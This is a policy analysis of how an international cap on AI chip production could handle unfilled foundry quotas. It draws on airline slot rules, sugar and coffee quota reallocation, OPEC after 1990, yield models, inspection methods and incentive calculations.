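*Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate* (Kösters, Meier and Sieg, 2023) models a single airline choosing between long and short routes at a crowded airport. When the 80 percent rule forced the airline to fly more than it wanted, it favoured short flights. These "slot-rescue flights" reduced its profits, but passengers gained from the extra service.

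The best-known real case is Lufthansa in the winter of 2021–22. The EU had lowered the threshold to 50 percent because of the pandemic, but demand was still weak. The University of Münster's summary of the paper quotes Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, complaining of "18,000 additional, unnecessary flights during the winter, purely to secure our slots". Lufthansa had already cancelled 33,000 flights that winter.

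A Lufthansa spokesperson told DW that the "unnecessary" flights were open to passengers and cargo as usual. Lufthansa was asking for looser rules at the time, so it had a reason to give a high number of unnecessary flights. Business Traveller's *Ryanair tells Lufthansa to sell seats at low fares* (2022) reports the response of Ryanair, a rival that wanted the slots, which said Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply or release the slots.

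According to Which?'s *What are ghost flights and why are they so controversial*, Greenpeace estimated 100,000 such flights across Europe by scaling up Lufthansa's figure using the company's 17 percent market share. This assumes that every other airline behaved the same way, so the estimate adds no independent evidence.

Travel Weekly's *CAA figures show more than 14,000 ‘ghost flights’ amid pandemic* reports that 14,472 flights left UK airports between March 2020 and September 2021 with fewer than a tenth of their seats filled. The 80 percent rule can't have caused these flights, because the UK had suspended it throughout that period. Some of the planes were carrying cargo, and others may have been returning to base or collecting stranded passengers. If the rule had been in force, campaigners could easily have attributed all 14,472 flights to it.

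So there is good reason to think that airlines run some flights to protect slots, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

Airlines also take advantage of being allowed to miss 20 percent of their slots. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Sydney Airport Domestic Slot Audit Report* (2024) found "tactically higher" non-use on routes with frequent flights. On such a route, an airline can cancel one flight, move its passengers to the next and still keep both slots. A chip quota with the same margin might encourage producers to ask for about a quarter more than they plan to make.

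### Waivers during the pandemic and since

Governments suspended the 80 percent rule when the pandemic began and restored it in stages. The EU required 50 percent use in the winter of 2021–22, then proposed (Fortune, 2022) and adopted 64 percent for the following summer. The UK went from a full waiver to 70 percent that summer, as a minister explained in a *Parliamentary Debate*. Both returned to 80 percent in 2023.

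The war in the Middle East has since divided them. In May 2026, the European Commission said in its *Guidance clarifying certain EU rules applicable to passengers and tourism* (2026) that a jet fuel shortage could excuse unused slots but a high fuel price, in principle, could not. It saw no need yet for a general waiver. The EU's wider rules may still change, because the Commission began reviewing the slot regulation in late 2025, according to EBAA's *Airport rules on the runway* (2025).

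The UK instead created a temporary exception, described in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations* (2026). Airlines could return up to 10 percent of their slots during the summer 2026 season and keep their rights to them for the next year. The same applies this winter. Other airlines may use the returned slots. The department had first planned to leave them empty to save fuel, but airlines and airports broadly agreed that this would waste capacity.

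Only two of the 38 airlines that answered the department's consultation opposed the exception, and most wanted a limit of at least 20 percent. Every airport that answered opposed the exception. ACI EUROPE (2026), the airports' association, objected that nobody had shown there was a fuel shortage. Gatwick Airport challenged the regulations in court and lost in July. Challinor concludes in *Airport slot alleviation returns* that such waivers are now an established part of British policy.

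Airlines then returned very few slots. ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) records 7,564 returns out of about 970,000 slots, or 0.8 percent. British Airways' returns at Heathrow made up 44 percent of these. Also at Heathrow, Middle East Airlines returned all 42 slots in its first allowance, and Qatar Airways returned 176 of the 177 slots in its second allowance. This suggests the airlines closest to the war needed the relief and most others didn't. Airlines could also cancel flights under the normal 20 percent margin without telling anyone, so the total doesn't show how many slots went unused.

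A similar exception would help a foundry only with small problems. A node that is two quarters late could leave half of a year's quota unfilled, far more than 10 percent.

### Lending unused sugar quotas

The United States lets other countries sell it a fixed amount of sugar at a low tariff. Unlike a chip cap, which would be a hard limit, this quota can be exceeded, but the excess faces a much higher tariff. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the yearly total and the US Trade Representative (USTR) divides it among countries, according to USDA's *Sugar Import Program*.

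When countries report that they won't fill their shares of the US sugar quota, USTR can offer the unused amounts to others for the rest of the year. In fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), USTR reallocated 223,740 tonnes of raw cane sugar, about a fifth of the quota, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Unused In-Quota Quantity of Sugar TRQ Reallocated to Exporting Countries*. Brazil received 52,581 tonnes, Australia 30,098 and Argentina 15,592, while smaller exporters such as Bolivia got a few thousand each.

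USTR did not name the countries that gave up quota. The Philippines probably gave up the most, because it held about 145,000 tonnes and had sent no sugar to the United States under the quota since 2021. It received a share of the same size for fiscal 2025.

Australia and Argentina each received unused quota equal to 33.7 percent of their regular shares for fiscal 2027, which are listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sugar TRQs Allocated for FY 2027*. USTR therefore seems to divide unused quota in proportion to regular shares, much as the coffee agreements did.

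If a country loses the use of its share for one year, its allocation the next year is not affected. USTR (2025) allocates shares by "historical trade volumes", which date from 1975 to 1981. A country can therefore keep its share even if its sugar industry has shrunk since then, while countries whose industries have grown have to wait each year to see what others leave unused.

The timing of transfers has varied widely. USTR announced the fiscal 2024 transfer on 29 November 2023, two months into the year. In 2019, it announced the transfer on 25 June (USTR 2019), which left exporters about three months to find and ship the sugar. A wafer takes several months to become a finished chip, so a foundry with idle machines could use a transfer made in the second month of the year but not one made in the ninth.

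Temporary transfers can work between companies as well as countries. USDA limits how much sugar each American processor may sell. For fiscal 2026, it moved unused allowances from cane processors in Florida to cane processors in Louisiana that had more sugar than they were allowed to sell. It made similar transfers among beet processors.

The sugar rules also guard against a holder filling its share with somebody else's product. If a country imports more sugar than it exports, USTR requires proof of origin for the sugar it ships. Otherwise the country could buy cheap sugar abroad and resell it at the higher American price. A chip agreement would need a similar check, because Intel already buys processor dies from TSMC and could count them as its own.

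### What a threat of permanent loss would do to a foundry

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip agreement copied the airline rule and a foundry with a quota of 100,000 chips a year was on course to make 70,000. It could save its whole quota by making another 10,000 on a process with a very low yield, at a loss of $2,000 each, or $20 million. If the full quota would bring in $50 million a year in profit once the process worked, the foundry should take the loss.

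A rule that removed only the amount below the threshold would weaken this incentive. By spending the same $20 million, the foundry would then save a quota of 10,000 chips, worth $5 million a year, so it would need four good years to recover the money. Much of the incentive to waste wafers comes from the airline rule's sharp cut-off, which an agreement could avoid.

If the agreement counted wafers started instead of working chips, the foundry could protect its quota even more cheaply by running wafers it expected to scrap. It would not need memory, packaging or a customer for any of them.

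Scrapped wafers differ somewhat from empty flights because making some of them might help engineers fix the process. This would help less if the foundry ran the same flawed recipe thousands of times just to reach a production target.

The foundry could also fill its quota on an older node, for example by making 5 nm chips if its 2 nm process failed. Like the short flights in Kösters, Meier and Sieg's model, this would be the cheapest use that still counts. If the cap counted chips, the foundry would keep its quota while supplying less computing capacity than planned. Governments that wanted to limit AI might accept this, but the foundry's customers would object. A cap that counted computing capacity would make this much harder to do.

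The third danger is that a quota holder launches a new process too early. Chipmakers already care about meeting announced dates. Samsung and TSMC both started 3 nm production with at most two days to spare, and had little output at first. Neither risked losing a quota, and that added risk might lead a company to freeze a design or start volume production before its engineers were ready. Intel's trouble with 18A came partly from trying to do too much at once, so more deadline pressure could plausibly have made it worse.

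The threat would probably matter less for chips than it did for airlines in the pandemic. Airlines had too few passengers but working planes, so they could always fly. A foundry with a failed process may be unable to reach 80 percent however much it spends. And while AI chips are scarce, it can probably sell whatever working chips it makes, so fewer would be wasted. The airline comparison fits best when a foundry has a usable process but no customers for it, as Samsung did for several years.

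### What a temporary transfer would do

If a foundry knew its quota would return the next year, it would have no reason to protect it by scrapping wafers or rushing a process. It could also announce a shortfall early without losing anything under the rule, although the coffee exporters' experience suggests it would still worry about the next negotiation.

The drawback is that the foundry would have no reason to give up quota it was unlikely ever to use. Suppose Rapidus received a quota for 2027 and its 2 nm process never worked well. Under the sugar rule, it could still hold the same quota in 2035. Other producers could make the missing chips each year, so world output need not fall at first. But one-year permissions would not justify building a new fab, so as their existing fabs aged, those producers might lose the spare capacity that the transfers depend on.

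Even an unused quota could help Rapidus, because investors and the Japanese government might keep funding the company partly for its guaranteed place in a restricted market. That funding could give Rapidus time to recover or just keep a failing company going, and a regulator would struggle to tell which in the first few years.

### Which excuses would cover a yield failure?

An agreement with a permanent penalty would need exemptions, but those used for airlines would not cover most yield failures. The table matches common causes of a chip shortfall with the nearest case in ACL's guidance. These matches are analogies, because the guidance does not cover chips.

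| Cause of the shortfall | Nearest airline case | Would ACL excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low yield in a node's first year | Ordinary mechanical faults | No |
| A new node or machine arrives late | Late delivery of aircraft | No |
| A supplier's faulty chemical ruins wafers | Safety grounding of an engine type | Yes, usually for one season |
| An earthquake closes the fab | Closure of an airport | Yes |
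| A government cuts off essential supplies | Withdrawal of permission to fly a route | Yes, for a limited time |
| Too few customers | Commercial cancellation | No |

The clearest case for excusing a yield failure is one caused by a faulty chemical. In early 2019, a bad batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, forced TSMC to scrap many wafers and cost it about $550 million in revenue that quarter. TSMC could identify the supplier, the batch and the date, and production soon recovered.

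Most yield problems have no such clear cause. Intel's three-year delay at 10 nm came mainly from its own ambitious design. Even if an outside event had started the delay, a one-season excuse would have expired long before the process worked.

The airline industry has pushed for wider excuses for leaving slots unused. *Justified Non-Utilization of Slots*, by the airlines' trade association IATA, assesses engine faults and aircraft manufacturing delays as possible grounds for relief. Foundries would have a similar argument about late machines. But if the agreement allowed that excuse, a foundry could order machines late, or order more than it needed, and blame the delivery date for a shortfall it had expected anyway.

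Foundries could also describe an ordinary defect as a supplier's fault. Chemicals, machines and the foundry's own settings all affect the same wafer, and the foundry would hold most of the evidence. The supplier might be reluctant to contradict one of its largest customers. When airlines claim that a grounding caused other cancellations, ACL requires them to prove it. A chip regulator could do the same if it had access to production records.

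The timing of a decision on relief also affects behaviour. ACL grants relief only after the event, so an airline that is unsure whether it will qualify may fly anyway. IATA's *Fuel Supply Disruption* asks coordinators to confirm relief in advance, six weeks at a time. Six weeks would be too short for a foundry, which has to decide months ahead whether to start wafers. To prevent waste, a regulator would need to accept or reject an excuse before the foundry makes that decision, when the evidence about yield would be weakest.

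Quota holders would probably lobby for lenient rules. In *Optimal Use-it-or-lose-it Rules for Airport Slot Management*, Czerny (2018) modelled an established airline facing a new competitor and found that the established airline preferred a lower use requirement than would be best overall. The British airlines' request to return 20 percent of their slots fits that result. A chip agreement might face stronger pressure, because the government judging a foundry's excuse for an unfilled quota could also own shares in the foundry, as the American government does in Intel and the Japanese government does in Rapidus.

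## What counts as unfilled, and how could a regulator tell?

Whether a yield failure counts as a shortfall depends on what the quota measures. A foundry with terrible yields can fill a quota for wafer starts while delivering very few chips, but it would fall far short of a quota for working dies. If the quota were set in computing capacity, a late node would also show up as a shortfall. A regulator with inspectors in the fabs could establish how many chips were produced, but it would struggle to tell whether the producer could have made more.

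### Wafers, dies or computing capacity

The simple yield formula applied earlier to Intel's 18A, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls the Poisson model, also shows how far wafers and dies can diverge. Take a die of 800 square millimetres (8 square centimetres), close to the largest that current machines can print. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 of them. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is

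$$Y = e^{-8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.45$$

and about 29 of the 64 dies work. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield falls to about 9 percent, and only 6 dies work. TechSpot puts mature nodes between 0.1 and 0.2, so a new node could easily be at 0.3.

Real yields on large dies are higher, partly because defects tend to cluster. If several land on one die, they leave others clean. Semiconductor Digest gives a formula that allows for this:

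$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{AD}{a}\right)^{-a}$$

where *a* is smaller when defects cluster more. With *a* set at 2 for illustration, the two yields become 51 and 21 percent, or about 33 and 13 dies.

Spare circuits and switched-off sections raise real yields further. Ramadan's *Redundancy Yield Model for SRAMS* describes how Intel replaced a whole faulty block of memory with a spare. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia's main version uses only 132 and another uses 114.

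This makes "working die" a flexible term. A foundry about to miss its quota could fill it with weaker chips by asking a customer to accept dies with fewer working blocks. If the quota were set in computing capacity, a regulator would see the shortfall.

Suppose a foundry plans to start 10,000 wafers a year on a new node with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and each die has twice the computing capacity of an H100. Its quota could be set at 10,000 wafers, 290,000 dies or 580,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses the simple formula to show how much of each quota the foundry would fill.

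| What happens | Wafer starts | Working dies | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Defects are three times as common | 100% | 21% | 21% |
| The node is late, and the foundry makes chips half as powerful on an older one | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Customers order only half the wafers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Outsiders already have this problem with Intel. Shilov puts its 18A capacity at around 30,000 wafer starts a month, but adds that without knowing the yields it is hard to say whether Intel can make enough processors. If Intel used all those wafers for 800 square millimetre dies, it would get about 870,000 working dies a month at the lower defect density and about 180,000 at the higher one.

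Wafer starts are still a tempting unit because they are easy to count. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) with the US government measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant's in packages per year. The agreement covers a grant under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories.

But a cap on wafers would not hold AI chip output steady. If a foundry reduced its defects from 0.3 to 0.1 per square centimetre, the same number of wafers would produce almost five times as many chips. An agreement meant to limit AI would almost certainly have to account for that growth.

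Computing capacity fits the purpose better. Koopmanschap and Barten mention two possible measures, operations per second and total processing performance, which also accounts for how many bits each operation handles. Neither covers memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model. Designers might therefore get more useful work out of the same quota by improving the memory. MIRI's draft treaty doesn't settle which measure to use, because it leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written.

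### Where and when to count

The regulator would also have to choose where in the production chain to count output. Semiconductor Digest notes that chips are also lost in packaging and testing, so the final yield can be markedly lower than the die yield. If the regulator counted dies as they left the fab, a foundry with no HBM could fill its quota while its good dies sat in storage. Counting finished chips would leave that foundry short of its quota even though its own process worked.

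Finished chips seem the better basis for the quota, since a bare die can't train anything. But a producer could then stockpile unpackaged dies outside its quota and package them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow chips from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. A regulator with counts from several of these stages could base the quota on finished chips and still watch for a growing stockpile of dies.

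A new production line can fall short of its quota even if nothing goes wrong. If it starts wafers at a steady rate from 1 January and takes six months to turn them into finished chips, it delivers half a year's worth by 31 December, even with perfect yield. A first-year quota has to allow for this delay.

### What outsiders know about yield

Outsiders can't rely much on press reports of yields, as coverage of Intel's 18A process shows. TechSpot, citing people who had seen internal test data, reported that the yield was about 10 percent in the summer of 2025. Intel disputed the figure but wouldn't give its own. Wccftech, writing before the first 18A products went on sale, put the yield at around 55 to 65 percent.

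Intel's own statements don't match either report very well. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reports Tan saying in May that the yield was improving by 7 to 8 percent a month. If that means each month's yield was 1.07 times the previous month's, and the rate held throughout, the 70 percent Tan gave in November 2026 implies about 25 percent in August 2025. The rate may well have varied, so this is only a rough check.

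Defect figures don't settle the matter. According to TechSpot, the research firm BlueFin suggested in mid-2026 that 18A had probably reached the lower end of the range for mature nodes, or about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the simple formula gives a yield of about 89 percent for Panther Lake's main 18A die, which covers roughly 1.14 square centimetres. A 70 percent yield would imply 0.31 defects per square centimetre. BlueFin may have been too optimistic, or Tan's figure may exclude dies that work but run too slowly to sell.

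Even the manufacturer doesn't know its yield exactly. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that tests miss some defects and that manufacturers get little data on chips after selling them.

A foundry also has reasons to overstate its yield to customers and investors, and to understate it to the regulator if a low yield would qualify it for an exemption.

An agreement could set these motives against each other by requiring the foundry to send each customer the yield figures it gave the regulator for that customer's chips. A customer knows how many good dies it received and often how many wafers it paid for, so it could spot a false figure. A foundry that exaggerated its problems would also risk losing customers. This would work well for TSMC and Samsung but poorly for Intel, because Intel's own product divisions buy nearly all of its foundry's output.

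### What inspectors could check

Researchers have mostly studied how to catch a country making too many chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting fabs to establish the number and type of chips they produce. Those inspectors would have little reason to ask why a wafer produced so few good dies. A regulator judging a shortfall would need more detailed evidence.

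Wafer counts are the easiest to get, and the regulator could compare them with deliveries from the few companies that supply blank wafers. If the count is low, yield isn't the whole explanation. The fab may have had too few customers, or its machines may have been late or broken.

Machine records could help a regulator tell why a quota went unfilled. Fab software logs when each wafer enters each machine and which recipe the machine runs. Inspectors could use these logs to see whether the machines stood idle, waited for repairs or made phone processors instead.

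Test data is the most direct evidence of yield. Before cutting up a wafer, a foundry tests each die and records the results on a map of the wafer. IEEE distinguishes between random defects, clashes between a design and the process, and variation between wafers and batches. Random defects are scattered, while a clash with the design tends to ruin the same part of many dies. A sudden drop in yield from one batch to the next might support a claim that a supplier delivered a bad chemical.

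A foundry could understate its yield by setting an unreasonably strict test and throwing away good dies. Inspectors could catch a large understatement by retesting a few rejects. If a foundry reported a yield of 9 percent when the true figure was 45 percent, about 40 percent of its rejects would work, and the chance that ten random rejects all failed would be less than 1 percent. If the true figure was 12 percent, inspectors would need to retest about 100 rejects to have a 96 percent chance of finding one that works.

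But retesting can't show whether a foundry made bad wafers because it wasn't trying hard enough. It might have assigned its best engineers to phone chips or put off buying a machine. Some choices that reduce output are sensible. Intel accepted slower production on 18A for a time while it steadied the yield. Machine records would show the slower pace, but not how many good chips Intel would have made by going faster.

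The best evidence of a deliberate shortfall might come from interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both to work for many kinds of claims, including claims about chip production. An engineer would probably know about an order to hold back output, but might not know whether a larger budget would have fixed the process, and the company's directors might not know either.

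If the rule ignored causes, as the 1976 coffee rule did, the regulator would need to know only how many chips the producer had made.

### The milestones in the CHIPS Act grants

Intel's CHIPS Act agreement of November 2024 was the closest thing to a government check on whether a chipmaker is keeping to its plans. It offered Intel up to $7.8 billion for factories in four states, plus $65 million for training workers. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), the money depended on meeting milestones, including ones for spending, construction, process development, wafer production and winning outside customers.

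Several of the agreement's terms would suit a chip quota. Intel had to prove it had reached a milestone before it was paid, and officials and their consultants could visit the factories, with reasonable notice, to check. Intel did not have to reveal manufacturing recipes, and outside consultants had to sign confidentiality agreements. A quota regulator could accept the same limits if it only needed to count wafers and good dies, though it might need the recipes to judge a producer's excuse for a shortfall.

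The agreement also gave each milestone an expected date and a later final date, after which Intel could no longer claim the money. A quota rule could similarly lend a producer's quota to others after the first date and review the producer's baseline only after the second. Missing a customer milestone didn't block payment for other milestones, so the government treated weak demand differently from a technical failure. Intel also had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the expected dates. A regulator could use that standard to judge whether a producer tried hard enough, but it would let a foundry favour phone chips if they were more profitable.

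A company can reach spending and construction milestones while its yields are poor. Bend Bulletin's *Intel gets $7.9 billion chips award for US factory expansion* (2024) quotes an official saying that Intel would qualify for at least $1 billion that year for milestones it had already reached. At about that time, Intel's 18A process was missing its readiness date.

The arrangement lasted nine months, until August 2025, when the government agreed to take shares in Intel and the two sides rewrote the agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that they deleted the milestone schedule, the reporting rules and the article containing the inspection rights. They also redefined each project's completion date as the day Intel's total eligible spending reached the maximum award. Intel certified that it had already spent that much, and received $5.7 billion. A quota regulator could lose its evidence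 in the same way if a government with a stake in a producer could renegotiate the terms alone.

Samsung's grant of up to $4.745 billion has similar conditions. According to NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*, the government pays as Samsung completes construction, technology, production and commercial milestones, and tracks progress through financial and other reports. Data Center Dynamics notes that the milestones are not public.

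Outsiders can check only the dates that officials announce, not how many good dies a factory will make when it opens. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Samsung's first Taylor factory would begin production in 2026 and the second in 2027. Samsung now expects mass production at Taylor to begin in 2027, so the delay is visible to outsiders.

### When does it pay to declare a shortfall early?

A producer will usually know more about its process than any inspector, so an agreement might do better to reward it for declaring a shortfall. The 1976 coffee agreement did this by returning 30 percent of a declared shortfall the next year. A simple calculation, which does not come from the coffee treaties or any published study, shows how strong that incentive would be.

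Suppose a foundry has a probability *p* of making the last 10,000 chips of its quota and otherwise makes none of them. If it keeps the quota, it can expect to sell 10,000 × *p* chips. If it declares a shortfall, it sells none of them this year but may make 3,000 extra next year. It should declare only if *p* is below 0.3, assuming that it earns the same profit on each chip in both years, doesn't mind waiting and can certainly use the extra quota. A foundry with a 40 percent chance of making the chips would therefore not declare a shortfall, even though it would probably fail to make them.

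A penalty works slightly differently because the foundry pays it only if it fails. Suppose it loses *c* chips of next year's quota for each chip it neither makes nor declares. Keeping the quota is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) for each doubtful chip, and declaring is worth *b*, the bonus. The foundry should declare if

$$p < \frac{b + c}{1 + c}$$

| Rule | The foundry declares if its chance of success is below |
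|---|---|
| No bonus or penalty | Never declares |
| 30% bonus | 30% |
| 30% penalty | 23% |
| 100% penalty | 50% |
| 30% bonus and 30% penalty | 46% |
| 30% bonus and 100% penalty | 65% |

If the regulator wants foundries to declare every shortfall that is more likely than not, it could take away one chip of future quota for each undeclared missing chip, without offering a bonus. But a larger penalty gives a foundry more reason to count bad dies as good or to fill its quota wastefully. If the quota counted wafer starts, a yield failure would incur no penalty.

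The coffee penalty of 1983 was much weaker. If the Council had kept the next year's total unchanged, a country with a tenth of the quota would have lost only a tenth of the amount it failed to declare. By the same formula, that country would have gained by declaring a shortfall only if its chance of shipping the coffee was below about 9 percent. The threshold would be just under 6 percent for a chipmaker with 6 percent of the cap and 47 percent for one with 90 percent. The rule would therefore have the least effect on the small producers most likely to fall short.

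Both incentives also weaken when a producer expects its problems to last. If a foundry has only a 50 percent chance of using next year's quota, a 30 percent bonus makes declaring worthwhile only when its chance of filling this year's quota is below 15 percent. With the 100 percent penalty, that threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent. A foundry facing a three-year delay might not care about either incentive.

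A foundry would usually expect to make some of the doubtful chips, and could declare part of its quota. Suppose it has a quota of 100,000 and thinks any output between 20,000 and 100,000 is equally likely. With a 30 percent bonus, it should keep a quota of 76,000, the level it has a 30 percent chance of reaching, and declare the other 24,000. On average it would still fall 19,600 chips short of its remaining quota, and nobody else would have had notice to make them.

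The foundry would have to make this decision with little evidence. At the end of June, about the latest useful date for declaring, it might have only a few months of results from finished wafers.

The foundry could also lose customers by declaring. If the lost orders were worth 20 percent of the profit on the declared chips, a 30 percent bonus would leave a net gain of only 10 percent, and the foundry would declare only if it was almost certain to fail. If they were worth 30 percent or more, it would never declare. A regulator could try to prevent the loss of customers by publishing only the total of all declared shortfalls, but with so few producers, customers could probably guess which one had declared.

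## Does reallocation reward the incumbent?

Reallocation would give the incumbent extra sales in the year of a shortfall, and a badly written rule could make the gain permanent. For AI chips, the incumbent is almost certainly TSMC, the only producer likely to have many idle machines under a cap. Whenever Samsung, Intel or Rapidus fell short, TSMC would make the missing chips. If governments later recalculated quotas from recent output, TSMC would get a larger quota for having made those chips, and the producers that fell short would get smaller ones. A producer with a smaller quota has less reason to invest and more trouble attracting customers, so it might well fall short again.

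Coffee and oil each offer a partial test of this worry.

### Who gained from the coffee quotas

*Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System* (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989) presents a World Bank model of the coffee market with 31 exporting countries and regions and 22 importing countries. For exporters that grew about 70 percent of the world's coffee, the model traced how prices affected the planting of trees and, years later, the harvest. When quotas applied, the model fixed each country's exports to members. Without quotas, exports depended on prices, harvests and stocks, and the model solved for the price at which importers would buy everything on offer. Akiyama and Varangis compared the model's results with actual prices and output for 1974 to 1984, then simulated 1981 to 1986 with and without quotas.

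The quotas steadied prices. Without them, coffee would have cost 24 percent more in 1986, when prices jumped because of the previous year's drought in Brazil. But they also reduced exporters' real revenue, except for large producers such as Brazil and Colombia.

Large exporters did better because selling more coffee earned them little or nothing. If an exporter with a share *s* of the market sells one more bag and everyone else's sales stay the same, its revenue rises by

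$$MR = P\left(1 - \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *P* is the price and *ε* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The study's estimates of *ε* for importing countries mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.3, a country with 30 percent of the market, about Brazil's share, gains nothing from the extra bag, because the lower price on all its other bags cancels out the sale. A country with 3 percent of the market keeps 90 percent of the price. Export limits therefore cost Brazil very little and cost a small exporter with coffee to spare a good deal.

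Production costs mattered as well as size. In the study's projections for 1990 to 2000, most exporters would earn more with quotas than without them. Without quotas, low-cost producers such as Costa Rica and Indonesia could make up for lower prices by exporting much more, but high-cost producers such as Ethiopia and El Salvador would lose both sales and revenue. Intel and Rapidus probably have higher costs than TSMC, so a cap that kept chip prices high might help them survive, whether or not shortfalls were reallocated.

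The study compares a world with quotas to one without. It doesn't isolate the redistribution of shortfalls, so it can't show whether it favoured Brazil. Exporters like Indonesia sold a lot of coffee to non-members, but the study takes those exports as given because there were no reliable prices for them.

*Mild arabica coffee trade at a time of market regulation*, a later statistical study by Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró, found that the agreements brought few benefits to Costa Rica and more to Colombia, at least in their early versions. Both countries export high-quality Arabica, so the difference is hard to attribute to quality. But the study compares only a few countries, and it doesn't isolate the effect of redistribution either.

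The revenue formula implies that a dominant producer might earn more if nobody made the missing chips than if it made them itself. Suppose a producer has 80 percent of the cap, another producer's shortfall is 6 percent of the cap, and *ε* is 0.5. If the shortfall is retired, prices rise by about 13 percent, and so does the dominant producer's revenue. If the dominant producer makes the missing chips, prices don't change and its revenue rises by 7.5 percent, minus the cost of making them. Roughly, it prefers retirement whenever *ε* is smaller than its share of the cap.

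Nobody knows *ε* for AI chips under a cap, and Nvidia and other designers might keep most of any price rise. But refusing to reallocate a shortfall might still reward the incumbent.

### How much Saudi Arabia kept after 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the oil of both countries disappeared from the market and OPEC let its other members replace it. The table shows output in millions of barrels a day, from the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004).

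| Year | Saudi Arabia | Saudi share of OPEC output | Kuwait | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 5.06 | 23% | 1.78 | 2.90 |
| 1991 | 8.12 | 35% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1993 | 8.20 | 33% | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| 1996 | 8.22 | 31% | 2.06 | 0.58 |
| 1998 | 8.39 | 29% | 2.09 | 2.15 |
| 2000 | 8.40 | 29% | 2.08 | 2.57 |

Between 1989 and 1991, Saudi Arabia provided about 57 percent of the extra oil from members other than Iraq and Kuwait. By 2000, Kuwait was producing more than it had before the war, and Iraq was producing nearly nine-tenths of its prewar output. Saudi output was still 3.3 million barrels a day above its 1989 level. Saudi Arabia had kept all the extra barrels and about half its gain in share.

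Saudi Arabia fought hard to keep its gains. In September 1991, it announced that it would produce 8.5 million barrels a day for the rest of the year whether or not Iraq resumed exports, and threatened to leave OPEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Impending Return of Kuwait, Iraq Strains OPEC Ties* (1991). MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992) reports that at the next big meeting, in February 1992, Saudi Arabia wanted the other members to recognise its 35 percent share of all future ceilings, but they granted that share only temporarily. Even then, Saudi Arabia would cut its output only to 8 million barrels a day, slightly more than the deal allowed, according to *WORLD OIL FLOW SLIPS IN 1991 AMID MIDEAST, U.S.S.R. WOES* (Beck, 1992).

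For the next few years, the refusal made little practical difference. Kuwait, whose fields were recovering, had to argue for its old place in the quotas. In mid-1993 it asked for 2.16 million barrels a day, and Oil & Gas Journal's *KUWAIT TO BOOST OIL PRODUCTION DESPITE LACK OF ACCORD BY OPEC* quotes its delegation claiming parity with members of "similar capacity and historical quotas". Kuwait rejected OPEC's offer and set its own output for the summer. In September it settled for 2 million, up from 1.6 million, while Saudi Arabia kept its 8 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ NEWSLETTER*.

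OPEC made room for Kuwait by raising its overall ceiling from 23.58 to 24.52 million barrels a day, so Saudi Arabia didn't have to give anything back. That ceiling was still in force in 1995, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC RETAINS QUOTAS, WARNS OF NOVEMBER TREMORS* shows. A cap meant to limit AI would not normally rise to make room for a recovering foundry, so TSMC would have to cut its production, which nobody managed to make Saudi Arabia do.

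By 1992, Saudi Arabia also needed the money. MERIP reports the Iranian view that the royal family needed at least $45 billion a year to pay for public spending and its alliances, equal to the revenue from about 8 million barrels a day at the prices of the time. TSMC could similarly come to depend on borrowed quota if it relied on that quota when buying machines or signing long contracts.

But the invasion explains only part of the Saudi gain. Saudi Arabia had produced 9.9 million barrels a day in 1980, about 37 percent of OPEC's output, so its 1989 share was unusually low. OPEC's total output also grew by about a third between 1989 and 2000. Saudi Arabia already claimed about a quarter of the ceiling before the invasion, and a quarter of OPEC's output in 2000 would have been 7.3 million barrels a day. This suggests the crisis left it with a lasting gain closer to 1.1 million barrels a day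 than 3.3 million.

Even some of that gain may have come from investment. Country Studies' *Oil Industry in the 1990s* notes that Saudi Arabia planned to expand its capacity further, partly because capacity helped members bargain for larger quotas. The oil case shows that a temporary transfer can become lasting without formal agreement, but not how often that would happen.

### One shortfall under four rules

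An invented example helps show how the rules differ. Suppose the cap is 1 million wafers a year. Producer A, the incumbent, has a quota of 800,000, B has 120,000 and C has 80,000. The quotas count finished wafers with a normal yield, so a yield failure counts as a shortfall. B's new process goes wrong and it makes only 60,000. A has plenty of idle machines. C has none this year but could make a few thousand more wafers next year.

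| Rule | World output in the bad year | A's quota next year | B's quota next year | C's quota next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reallocation | 940,000 | 800,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Coffee's 1976 rule | 1,000,000 | 782,000 | 138,000 | 80,000 |
| Coffee's 1983 rule, shortfall not declared | 940,000 | 854,500 | 120,000 | 85,500 |
| Permanent loss | 940,000 | 854,500 | 60,000 | 85,500 |

Under the 1976 rule, B declares its shortfall early and A makes the missing 60,000 wafers. The next year, A gives back 30 percent of them, or 18,000. A has a net gain of 42,000 wafers over the two years if B recovers, and no producer's long-term share changes.

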